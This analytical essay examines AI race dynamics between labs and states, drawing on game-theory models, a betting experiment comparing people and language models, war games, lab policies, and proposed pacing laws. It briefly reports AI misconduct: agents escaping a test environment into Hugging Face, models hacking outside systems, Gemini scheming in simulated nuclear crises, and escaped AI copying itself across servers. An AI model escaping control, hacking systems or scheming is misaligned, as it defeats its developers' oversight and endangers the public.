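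Faster news can do harm when a company suspects that its rival will never stop. The company wants proof that the rival has stopped before it stops too, and it loses less by waiting for that proof when news travels faster. In one example, each side thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational enough to stop. The two can agree to stop at the same moment if news takes 2.5 units of time to arrive on average, but not if it takes one. If it takes less than about 0.56, a company can stop first and trust a rational rival to follow.

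### Which results depend on the assumptions?

The models disagree about several things that matter to safe racing.

| Model | A longer lead | More hostility | Better information | Can the loser's system cause a disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safer | More dangerous | Usually more dangerous | No |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Safer if both sides know about it | More dangerous | Depends on decisiveness | Only in one version |
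| Stafford and colleagues | Depends on hostility and on the follower | More dangerous or no change | Not studied | Only until somebody wins |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Leader less willing to wait | Can make restraint easier | Makes restraint easier | Only if it reaches the frontier |

The disagreement about information is smaller than it looks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but choose only once, so they cannot respond to anything a rival does later. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies observe each other's progress over time and can speed up if a rival stops cooperating. An agreement between states would be more like the second situation, so Armstrong's result is a weak argument against verification. It is a better argument against publicizing how close the race is when no agreement exists.

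Hostility has opposite effects for a similar reason. If the race ends when one side wins, a side that hates the thought of its rival winning has a reason to cut corners on safety. If the race continues and each side can punish the other by speeding up, a side that would suffer more from its rival's progress has more to lose from racing, and so more reason to show restraint. Nuclear deterrence works in roughly this way.

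The case for a longer lead is also weaker than the simple formula implies, because a leader may be able to take more precautions and still choose not to. Fudenberg and Koh observe that when a follower falls further behind, the leader becomes less inclined to stop and wait for it.

In almost all models of technology races, developers who act separately can end up taking more risk than they would accept if they decided together, provided the danger is substantial. This holds whether they calculate perfectly or copy each other, and whether they choose once or continuously. The main exceptions are when the danger is so low that racing suits everyone, or so high that each side slows down on its own.

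In most of these models, making AI more dangerous makes developers more careful. But Fudenberg and Koh show that it can make them less careful if the danger remains after everyone stops. In that case, a company stops only when its profits would grow more slowly than λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ is the current risk, λ′ is how fast further development raises it, and *r* is the discount rate. If *r* is 0.1 and λ′ is 0.05, a company facing a risk of 0.1 stops once further development raises profits by less than 25 percent per unit of time. At a risk of 0.5, it continues until the figure falls to about 8 percent, because it already expects disaster and has little left to protect.

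These models also assume that the competitors agree about how dangerous the technology is. American and Chinese leaders may disagree about this, and so may two American companies. If one side believes λ is above the upper boundary and the other believes it is below the lower one, the first will want to slow down and the second will keep racing. A longer lead would give the worried side more time to be careful, but the other side would have no reason to slow down too without shared evidence of the danger.

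## Do people take more risks when they race?

Game theory shows what rivals would do if they followed certain rules of behavior, while experiments and war games show what people actually do, though for much lower stakes. Earlier research on contests suggests that people often take more risks when they are losing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) note in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* that people also tend to do so when they are unlikely to win otherwise, or when the winner takes most of the reward, though the effect depends on the details of the contest. Outside the laboratory, Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero found in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012) that weightlifters just behind the leaders took greater risks.

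None of that research involved a dangerous technology, so Fernández Domingos and Han designed a game that did, at least in name.

### A two-player race for £2

Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, 340 finished the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against another participant's company. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 unit if both played safe and 2 if both played unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

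The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further by the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

At the end of the race, only a winner could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

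The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise safe | Always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
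| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

In the two higher-risk groups, a pair that always played safe did much better than a pair that always played unsafe. But one unsafe step against a safe rival won the whole prize at little risk. Players in Armstrong and colleagues' model are likewise tempted to be only slightly less careful than the other side. In the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, two unsafe players earned slightly more than two safe ones, so playing unsafe was not really a mistake there.

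### People copied each other

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but participants played unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. They also expected people who liked gambling to take more risks in the race, but participants' choices among real-money gambles in an earlier task did not predict how they played.

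The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, played unsafe 64 percent of the time. It differed from the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

People therefore responded to danger much less than theory suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, at its standard settings, predicts unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time as the maximum risk rises. The model came closer to the real results only when they assumed that people behave quite randomly. This gives advocates of safe racing little reason to hope that a frightening technology will make a rival careful.

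The other findings come from analyses that the researchers did not plan in advance. The clearest is that people copied their rivals. If the rival had just played unsafe, a player who otherwise had an even chance of playing unsafe would do so about 70 percent of the time. When the analysis allows for lasting differences between pairs, the effect is about half as large and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks from the start.

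The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title implies. In the most detailed version of the main analysis, being one step behind would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to about 57 percent, but only after a round in which both players had played safe. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. After a player's own unsafe choice, being behind made another one slightly less likely. In a simpler version, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to take risks.

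Unsafe play moves a player forward, so bold players tend to be in front. This can hide a real tendency for people to take risks when they fall behind. But the rules also gave followers a strong reason to be reckless, because a player who lost the race could not suffer a setback, so it is surprising that the effect was not larger.

The experiment also cannot show whether racing itself makes people take risks. Every participant had a rival, so there was no group of people developing the same technology alone.

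### Language models in the same race

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the human participants with language models that played the same game against copies of themselves. Five of the seven models were small, cheap versions, although the paper's subtitle describes them as frontier models. The table covers six of the seven. The last column shows how much a rival's previous choice helped to predict a player's next one, as a share of the total contribution of five factors.

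| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Predictive weight of the rival's previous choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

Most of the models were much more careful or much more reckless than people, and each model's play varied less than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, while every run by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. Opus played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Its opponent was another instance of Opus that did the same, so its 43 percent in the table probably isn't a sign of copying. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people but responded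 much less to its rival, so a similar average does not make a model a good substitute for human participants.

The models also responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. For GPT-5.4-nano, position made almost no difference. When the instructions said GPT-5-nano's company had a risk-loving executive, the leaders played unsafe more often than the players behind them, probably because unsafe play had put them in the lead.

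That description affected play more than anything else in the game. Changing the executive from the most cautious type to the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a government asked such a model for strategic advice, the answer might reflect the attitude toward risk expressed in the question.

The models may not have fully understood the race either. Pham and colleagues tested a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same rules with a different story.

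*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament in which language models managed simulated nuclear crises between fictional states. The models again had different styles. Claude controlled escalation skillfully, GPT was prone to wishful thinking, and Gemini schemed. If governments come to rely on AI advisers, how a crisis unfolds could depend partly on which company's model each side consults.

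### War games with experts

War games put better-informed people in more realistic situations, but their results are harder to measure. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Usually four teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and a game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Facilitators decide how the world responds to the teams' moves.

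*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In "quite a few games," the runner-up resorted to attack. Teams seldom agreed to slow down, and often broke the agreements they made. No team delayed deploying a system because of safety concerns. Some teams worked hard on safety, but their efforts failed when states that had fallen behind started conflicts.

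These results count against safe racing in two ways. Leaders did not use their lead to hold systems back for safety, and careful teams could not protect themselves from a desperate follower. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no counts, so "quite a few" could mean eight games or 20. Even if all 43 games were independent, seeing no delays would be compatible with a true delay rate of up to about 7 percent. OpenAI has also cancelled a release, which no team in the games did.

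The facilitators' own beliefs may have shaped the results too, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Because the moderator judged the ban's effect, a game like this is better evidence of what players are willing to do than of what would happen next.

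In one of RAND's exercises on AGI, participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that those who thought AGI would favor whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, one that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are slow partly because they give people a chance to object. The belief that finishing first is decisive makes a lead seem worth having, but it may also make a government less careful about how it uses that lead. However, participants who were already hawkish may have been more willing to believe in a first-mover advantage.

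In another exercise, participants playing the president's top security advisers faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* reports that finding out who was responsible became a key need, because the answer would shape the international response. In a tense race, a government could mistake a rival's accident for an attack.

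### Would a careful leader make its rival more careful?

A careful leader could make its rival more careful if followers copy what they see the leader do. But if followers take more risks because they are behind, the leader's precautions won't stop them, and a longer lead may make them more reckless.

The experiment offers some support for both ideas but more for the second. In the most detailed analysis, seeing a rival play unsafe had about the same estimated effect as being two steps behind. A player who always played unsafe against a safe rival would need four rounds to build a two-step lead. A leader that slowed down for safety would therefore help in two ways, by setting an example and by letting the follower come closer.

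But each participant could see every choice the other had made. China can easily see export controls and hear speeches about winning, but it cannot see how carefully American labs test their models. So the measures that lengthen a lead are more visible than the safety work the lead is supposed to make possible. To set an example, the United States would have to let China check what its labs were doing, which would require much of the same verification as a safety agreement. Fernández Domingos and Han likewise recommend more transparency, monitoring and credible commitments.

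Followers in the experiment also could not attack. In Intelligence Rising they could, and some attacked teams that had worked hard on safety. A leader's good example helps little if the follower mainly fears permanent defeat.

### From players to states

Ordinary people may be better stand-ins for leaders than they seem. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments run on both political elites and the general public, and found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways. The difference in situation is therefore probably a bigger problem than the use of Prolific participants. A person playing for £2 against an anonymous stranger has a couple of minutes to decide and no way to negotiate, while a government has advisers, spies, a history with its rival and months to think. These could make the government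 more careful or give it more reasons to be afraid.

Role-players in a war game are closer to real decision-makers, and some of them have been officials. But bold moves are easier for them to make than in a real crisis, because they know that nobody will die if they start a war and that the game will end that afternoon.

The most important difference for AI is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. If a setback also wiped out the rival's earnings, a selfish player would have no new reason to be careful, because their own loss would be the same. But losing to a reckless rival would become worse, so the player would have more reason to win. A player who cared about the other person would probably take fewer risks. Fernández Domingos and Han did not test which motive would be stronger.

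## What if the leading state's own companies race each other?

The United States has several frontier labs that each set their own pace, but advocates of safe racing usually treat the leading state as a single player that can decide to slow down. The national lead over China is the lead of whichever lab is in front, and that lab may have an American competitor just behind it. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the American labs are usually at most a few months apart and that China is seldom more than six to 12 months behind them.

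Suppose American lab A is one month ahead of American lab B and eight months ahead of the best Chinese lab. A pauses for three months to work on alignment, and everyone else carries on. B passes A after a month and ends up two months beyond the point where A stopped. The United States still leads China by seven months, only one month less than before. But the pause has done little for safety, because the most capable system now comes from a lab that never paused. To use the national lead for alignment work, A and B would have to pause together.

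### What the labs have promised and done

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it revised the policy and no longer promised to stop regardless of what other developers did. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In a close race, though, a lab may never be sure it is ahead.

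In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, would announce the adjustment, and would keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of some safety measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. These policies are understandable for companies that can't control their competitors, but together they mean that one careless release could weaken safeguards at several labs.

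Testing time has also shrunk. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models, while GPT-4's testers had months. One GPT-4 tester said some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. That may be true, but people still need time to think of dangers that nobody has written a test for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a later New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

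Labs sometimes slow down unilaterally. In autumn 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI had paused a training run because it needed more progress on alignment and on ways to monitor its models (Stan 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for capability research during the first 14 days after training, and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect it to lose its position because of the delay.

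But these steps are small. According to Parekh, Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments, and he wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is willing to wait 14 days on its own. Caution about a first trial may explain part of the difference, but competition is the obvious explanation for the rest.

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top." He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible for a practice like outside evaluation, which is fairly cheap and easy for recruits to notice. It is less convincing for slowing down, because a competitor gains from Anthropic's delay without copying it. Amodei also concedes that a race to the top works best for the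 leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### Gan's model of three labs

In November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled the speed of competing labs. In the model, three labs pass through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers. More capability research brings a lab to the end of the period sooner but leaves it less time to learn how to make its systems safe.

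Three labs compete for a large commercial prize, and a lab that arrives early is more likely to win it. If the other two are level with each other, a one-year head start raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent. A catastrophe at any lab destroys everything all three stood to gain.

To see why such labs hurry, let *V* be the reduction in danger if all *N* labs take one month longer. (Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, on a scale where 0.12 means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.) A lab that takes the extra month alone reduces the danger by only *V*/*N*, because its competitors' systems are as risky as before. The month costs it *r* in delayed income. It also costs κπ(*N* − 1)/*N* in worse odds of winning, where κ measures how strongly the odds depend on speed and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The lab is therefore willing to wait only if

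*V* ≥ *Nr* + κπ(*N* − 1).

If a common rule delays every lab equally, no lab's odds change and the labs get the whole reduction in danger, so waiting is worthwhile whenever *V* ≥ *r*. Gan sets *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 7.5 percent a month and π at 0.5. With these values, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if *V* is at least 8.25 percent, which is 33 times the 0.25 percent threshold for labs under a common rule.

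| Situation | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs, common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan also calculated what happens if one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule and the other two respond in their own interest. The other two slow down only a little, reducing the share of their computing power they use for capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve. A voluntary pledge by all three to follow the rule would not hold in this model, because each lab would gain by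 speeding up again.

The calculation leaves out foreign rivals. The best common rule lengthens takeoff by 51 months, while the United States leads China by only six to nine months. Even a 12-month delay is longer than that lead, and it leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. In this scenario, American labs could cooperate perfectly and still face almost even odds of catastrophe unless China slowed down too.

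### How much do the numbers mean?

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs are judgments, not measurements, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then set κ to the value that would make this their best choice. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to make labs go that fast, but it can't show that competition between real labs is that strong.

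Cooperation is less valuable when racing is less dangerous. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, a common rule reduces that chance to about 4 percent, and the threshold for a racing lab is only seven times as high as under the rule. If the chance from racing is below about 12 percent, no value of κ would lead labs to choose the research share that Gan assumed. In surveys, AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but these aren't directly comparable because they don't assume a fast takeoff.

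The benefit of slowing down, and so the 6 percent figure, also depends on the assumption that a few more months would help with alignment. In the model, each month of safety research at the normal rate cuts the remaining danger by about 8 percent. If labs learned nothing from the extra time, slowing down would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and even labs under a common rule would not do it.

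The reasoning behind the threshold depends less on these numbers. A lab has too little reason to wait as long as waiting helps its competitors win and removes only part of the danger.

### Does the number of labs matter?

More labs strengthen the incentive to race. In Gan's example, the threshold for accepting another month of delay is 5 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find something similar in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, where dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts effort toward speed. Gan assumes that each new lab brings its own computing power, so the two results rest on different assumptions about resources. If each new lab also adds its own danger, Gan finds that labs may race less hard, but total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates.

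Gan's most surprising remedy is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late and leave things out, so the remedy would work less well. Publishing would also give the findings to China. Secrecy protects America's lead, but it also gives American labs a reason to race, because it lets one get ahead of the others.

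### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies that train frontier models are to monitor the models' capabilities and alignment and make sure the models do not hack other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor check that these controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

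The accord creates no legal duties. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the accord mentions no consequences for a company that breaks it, and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called the accord "morally binding." Altman told Vanity Fair that in some sense it "has no real power," but he expected it to have some force between the companies because people would point to it.

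The accord also sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. The audits could still help if they led companies to do more safety research, though the accord does not require any particular amount. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, a slightly larger drop than one lab's restraint achieves. The labs would also race faster, which would undo part of the gain.

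Gan may be too pessimistic about voluntary promises, because each lab in the model picks one research share for the whole takeoff period and so can't retaliate if a competitor breaks its word. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can retaliate, and they can sometimes restrain each other without a government. In reality, outside auditors and regular meetings could make this easier if the auditors told each company what the others were doing, but the accord does not ask them to.

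David Sacks, who still advises Trump on AI, said the accord showed the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. He had responded similarly two weeks earlier, when Amodei called for a slowdown. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Sacks told the labs to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. On this view, American companies need not wait for Congress, let alone an international deal. This is a fair challenge to executives who say they want to slow down and then don't. But a lab that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still lose if it slows down first.

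Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval for new models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to prevent damage it could have to pay for. But it works poorly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, and courts award damages only after the harm is done.

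### Permission to slow down together

Companies that agreed to slow down might violate American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer. An agreement to delay better models could look like such a restriction. According to Stan, Altman said AI companies would need exemptions even to discuss slowing down together.

Antitrust law already leaves companies some room to cooperate. Justice Department guidance applies a more lenient test, the rule of reason, to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. Under this test, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks the model supports treating agreements on safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Saunders reports that by mid-September Congress had written the antitrust bill the labs wanted, but the House was due to vote that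 week on a bill about electricity costs instead.

Antitrust relief would remove an obstacle to the companies agreeing on the pace of research, and an excuse for not doing so. But it would only permit an agreement, and each company would still gain by secretly breaking it. The exemption would need to be narrow, because executives who meet to discuss the pace of research could also end up discussing prices.

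### Amodei's proposal for binding law

A law could bind companies that would rather not slow down. Amodei proposed one on November 30, 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and has five parts, which Parekh describes in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, without waiting for its release.
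- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs, much as bank examiners work inside banks.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- The government would stop companies from training or deploying models above set levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

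In September, Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capability research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Tying the limits to safety also makes them harder to enforce, since a regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge whether a model is aligned. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy analyst Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has settled what pacing means or how it would work, and fears that policymakers will adopt a badly designed version unless someone develops a better one first.

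A waiting period is easier to check, and the delay it causes is easier to estimate. Suppose a lab produces a much more capable model every six months. The wait would delay each new generation by at most two to three months, because the lab could continue its research with older models during it. After two generations, American labs would have lost as much as four to six months, which is most of a six-month lead and about half of a nine-month one. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect the real loss to be smaller, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

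Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He meant that established companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. In October he had criticized a draft bill by Anthropic that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley." A fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, but Congress could solve that by raising it regularly.

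His broader suspicion is harder to dismiss. A rule that delays every lab equally keeps them in the same order, which suits whoever is in front. Under Gan's common rule, restraint is acceptable partly because no lab loses its place. But a company trying to catch up may find that unfair. Amodei's proposal would burden Anthropic too, so self-interest is not the only explanation for it.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, so support for limits is no longer confined to one company. Their requests differed, however. OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on capability that rise only as safeguards are shown to work, but Parekh notes that they name no government role and no means of enforcement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves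 the chances of a law, but a law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### The government can already stop a release

The US government intervened several times in 2026 without a new law. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

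These cases show that the government can act within days when it wants to, but not that it can slow the race. A lab barred from releasing a model can often still use it to build the next one, and an order against one company gives its competitors a chance to catch up. Amodei wants the law to set out a regular procedure to prevent what he considers arbitrary and secretive decisions by officials. A predictable procedure would also make delays easier for labs to accept, because each would know that the others faced the same delay.

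### One national project

The government could end the domestic race by combining the labs into a single project. With one lab, Gan's condition for accepting another month of delay becomes *V* ≥ *r*, the same as under a common rule. The project could also pool the country's computing power. If both countries did so, the American advantage in computing power would rise from 3.5 times, Parrack's estimate for the leading lab, to nine times, his estimate for the whole country. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so the advantage in speed would rise from about 1.9 times to three times.

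OpenAI voluntarily promised something similar in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The labs have gone on competing, and for such a promise to take effect, a lab would have to admit that another was both ahead and trustworthy.

A single project might not slow down either. The United States ran its atomic bomb program as one project, largely for fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to building one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but the project continued at full speed. The country was still at war with Japan, so this isn't a pure test, but it suggests that removing competitors doesn't by itself make a government cautious. A national AI project would still be racing China, and officials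 who think as Michael Kuiken does would never feel far enough ahead to stop.

The most serious objection to merging the labs is that it would concentrate too much power. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought make this argument in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Several labs can limit what each other do, and their competition for customers spreads access to advanced AI, whereas whoever controlled a single project might face no comparable power anywhere in the country. They are less sure how a merger would affect the race with China or the risk of theft. A single project would be easier to guard, but it would also be a more tempting target and might push China to race harder.

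An American president or project director whose soldiers and police were obedient machines would have as little reason to fear a coup or revolt as the foreign dictator Aschenbrenner warned about. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar warn that advanced AI could let a few people seize power even in an established democracy, because they would no longer need many others to cooperate. They are especially worried about AI that is loyal to individual leaders, so a system perfectly aligned in that sense could be the most dangerous kind.

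Aschenbrenner replies that private control would be worse, since a chief executive answers to fewer institutions than a president does. That is a good argument against leaving one company with a monopoly on superintelligence. It is weaker against a law that binds several labs, which could slow them all without putting one person in charge. Under such a law, the labs would lose the advantage of pooling their computing power, and regulators would have to watch several companies at once. But Washington can inspect American labs and punish those that cheat, which it cannot do in China.

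## Would one state's safe AI protect it from another's unsafe AI?

Even if Congress regulated every American lab and the labs aligned everything they built, a Chinese lab's system could still do harm in the United States. This is the critics' second reply to safe racing. Its strength depends on how much of that harm a country could prevent with its own safe AI. Given months to prepare, the country could probably stop many attacks on its computers. An engineered pandemic would be harder to stop, and safe AI would do little against missiles that a rival's AI had launched by mistake.

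### How the harm would arrive

An AI system that escapes its developers can copy itself onto hacked or rented computers in any country. OpenAI's agents got from a test environment into Hugging Face, and a Chinese agent with the same abilities could reach American servers about as easily as Chinese ones.

A lab can also cause damage without losing control of anything. If it publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model privately and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects the main threat from AGI to come from this kind of spread, not from war between great powers. He fears that individuals and small groups could develop biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or run mass campaigns that undermine social cohesion. Aligning American models doesn't prevent this if people can use a Chinese model that does what they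 want.

Finally, a military could rely on AI that makes a mistake, such as reading an exercise as an attack. Weapons builders' miscalculations have hurt foreigners before. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most, but the bomb yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had left out of the calculation also reacted. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

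### Adding up the risks

A simple formula shows how domestic and foreign risks combine. Let *a* be the chance that the leader's own AI fails catastrophically, *b* the chance of a grave failure abroad, and *d* the share of such foreign failures that the leader can contain. (Here *d* is a share, not the decisive lead in months.) If the risks are independent,

total risk = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*(1 − *d*)).

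The table uses illustrative numbers, with *b* at 30 percent.

| Share of foreign failures contained | Total risk if *a* is 5% | Total risk if *a* is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 30% |
| 50% | 19% | 15% |
| 80% | 11% | 6% |
| 95% | 6% | 1.5% |

Perfect alignment at home sets only *a* to zero. If the leader can't contain any failures, this lowers its total risk by less than four percentage points. Containing one foreign failure in eight would lower it by about as much.

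Halving *b*, for instance by getting Chinese labs to adopt better safety methods, helps exactly as much as containing half of all foreign failures. But if a race made the rival less careful and raised *b* from 30 to 50 percent, the leader would have to contain 40 percent of foreign failures to bring its risk back to the original level.

A single value of *d* also hides large differences between kinds of failure. Suppose half of all grave foreign failures are escapes, of which the leader can contain 90 percent; 30 percent are misuse by third parties, of which it can contain 60 percent; and 20 percent are military accidents, of which it can contain 20 percent. Overall it contains 67 percent, which gives a total risk of about 14 percent when *a* is 5 percent. But military accidents, the rarest kind, make up almost half of the failures that get through, so a country with excellent cyber defenses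 could still be badly exposed.

The formula counts at most one grave failure abroad. If there were ten over the years and the leader had an 80 percent chance of containing each, the chance of containing all ten would be 11 percent. More developers would also be likely to increase *b*. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, pointed out in 2022 that the situation would be frightening even if safe AI took only 10 percent more effort than dangerous AI, because so many developers might skip the extra effort.

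### What a careful leader could do

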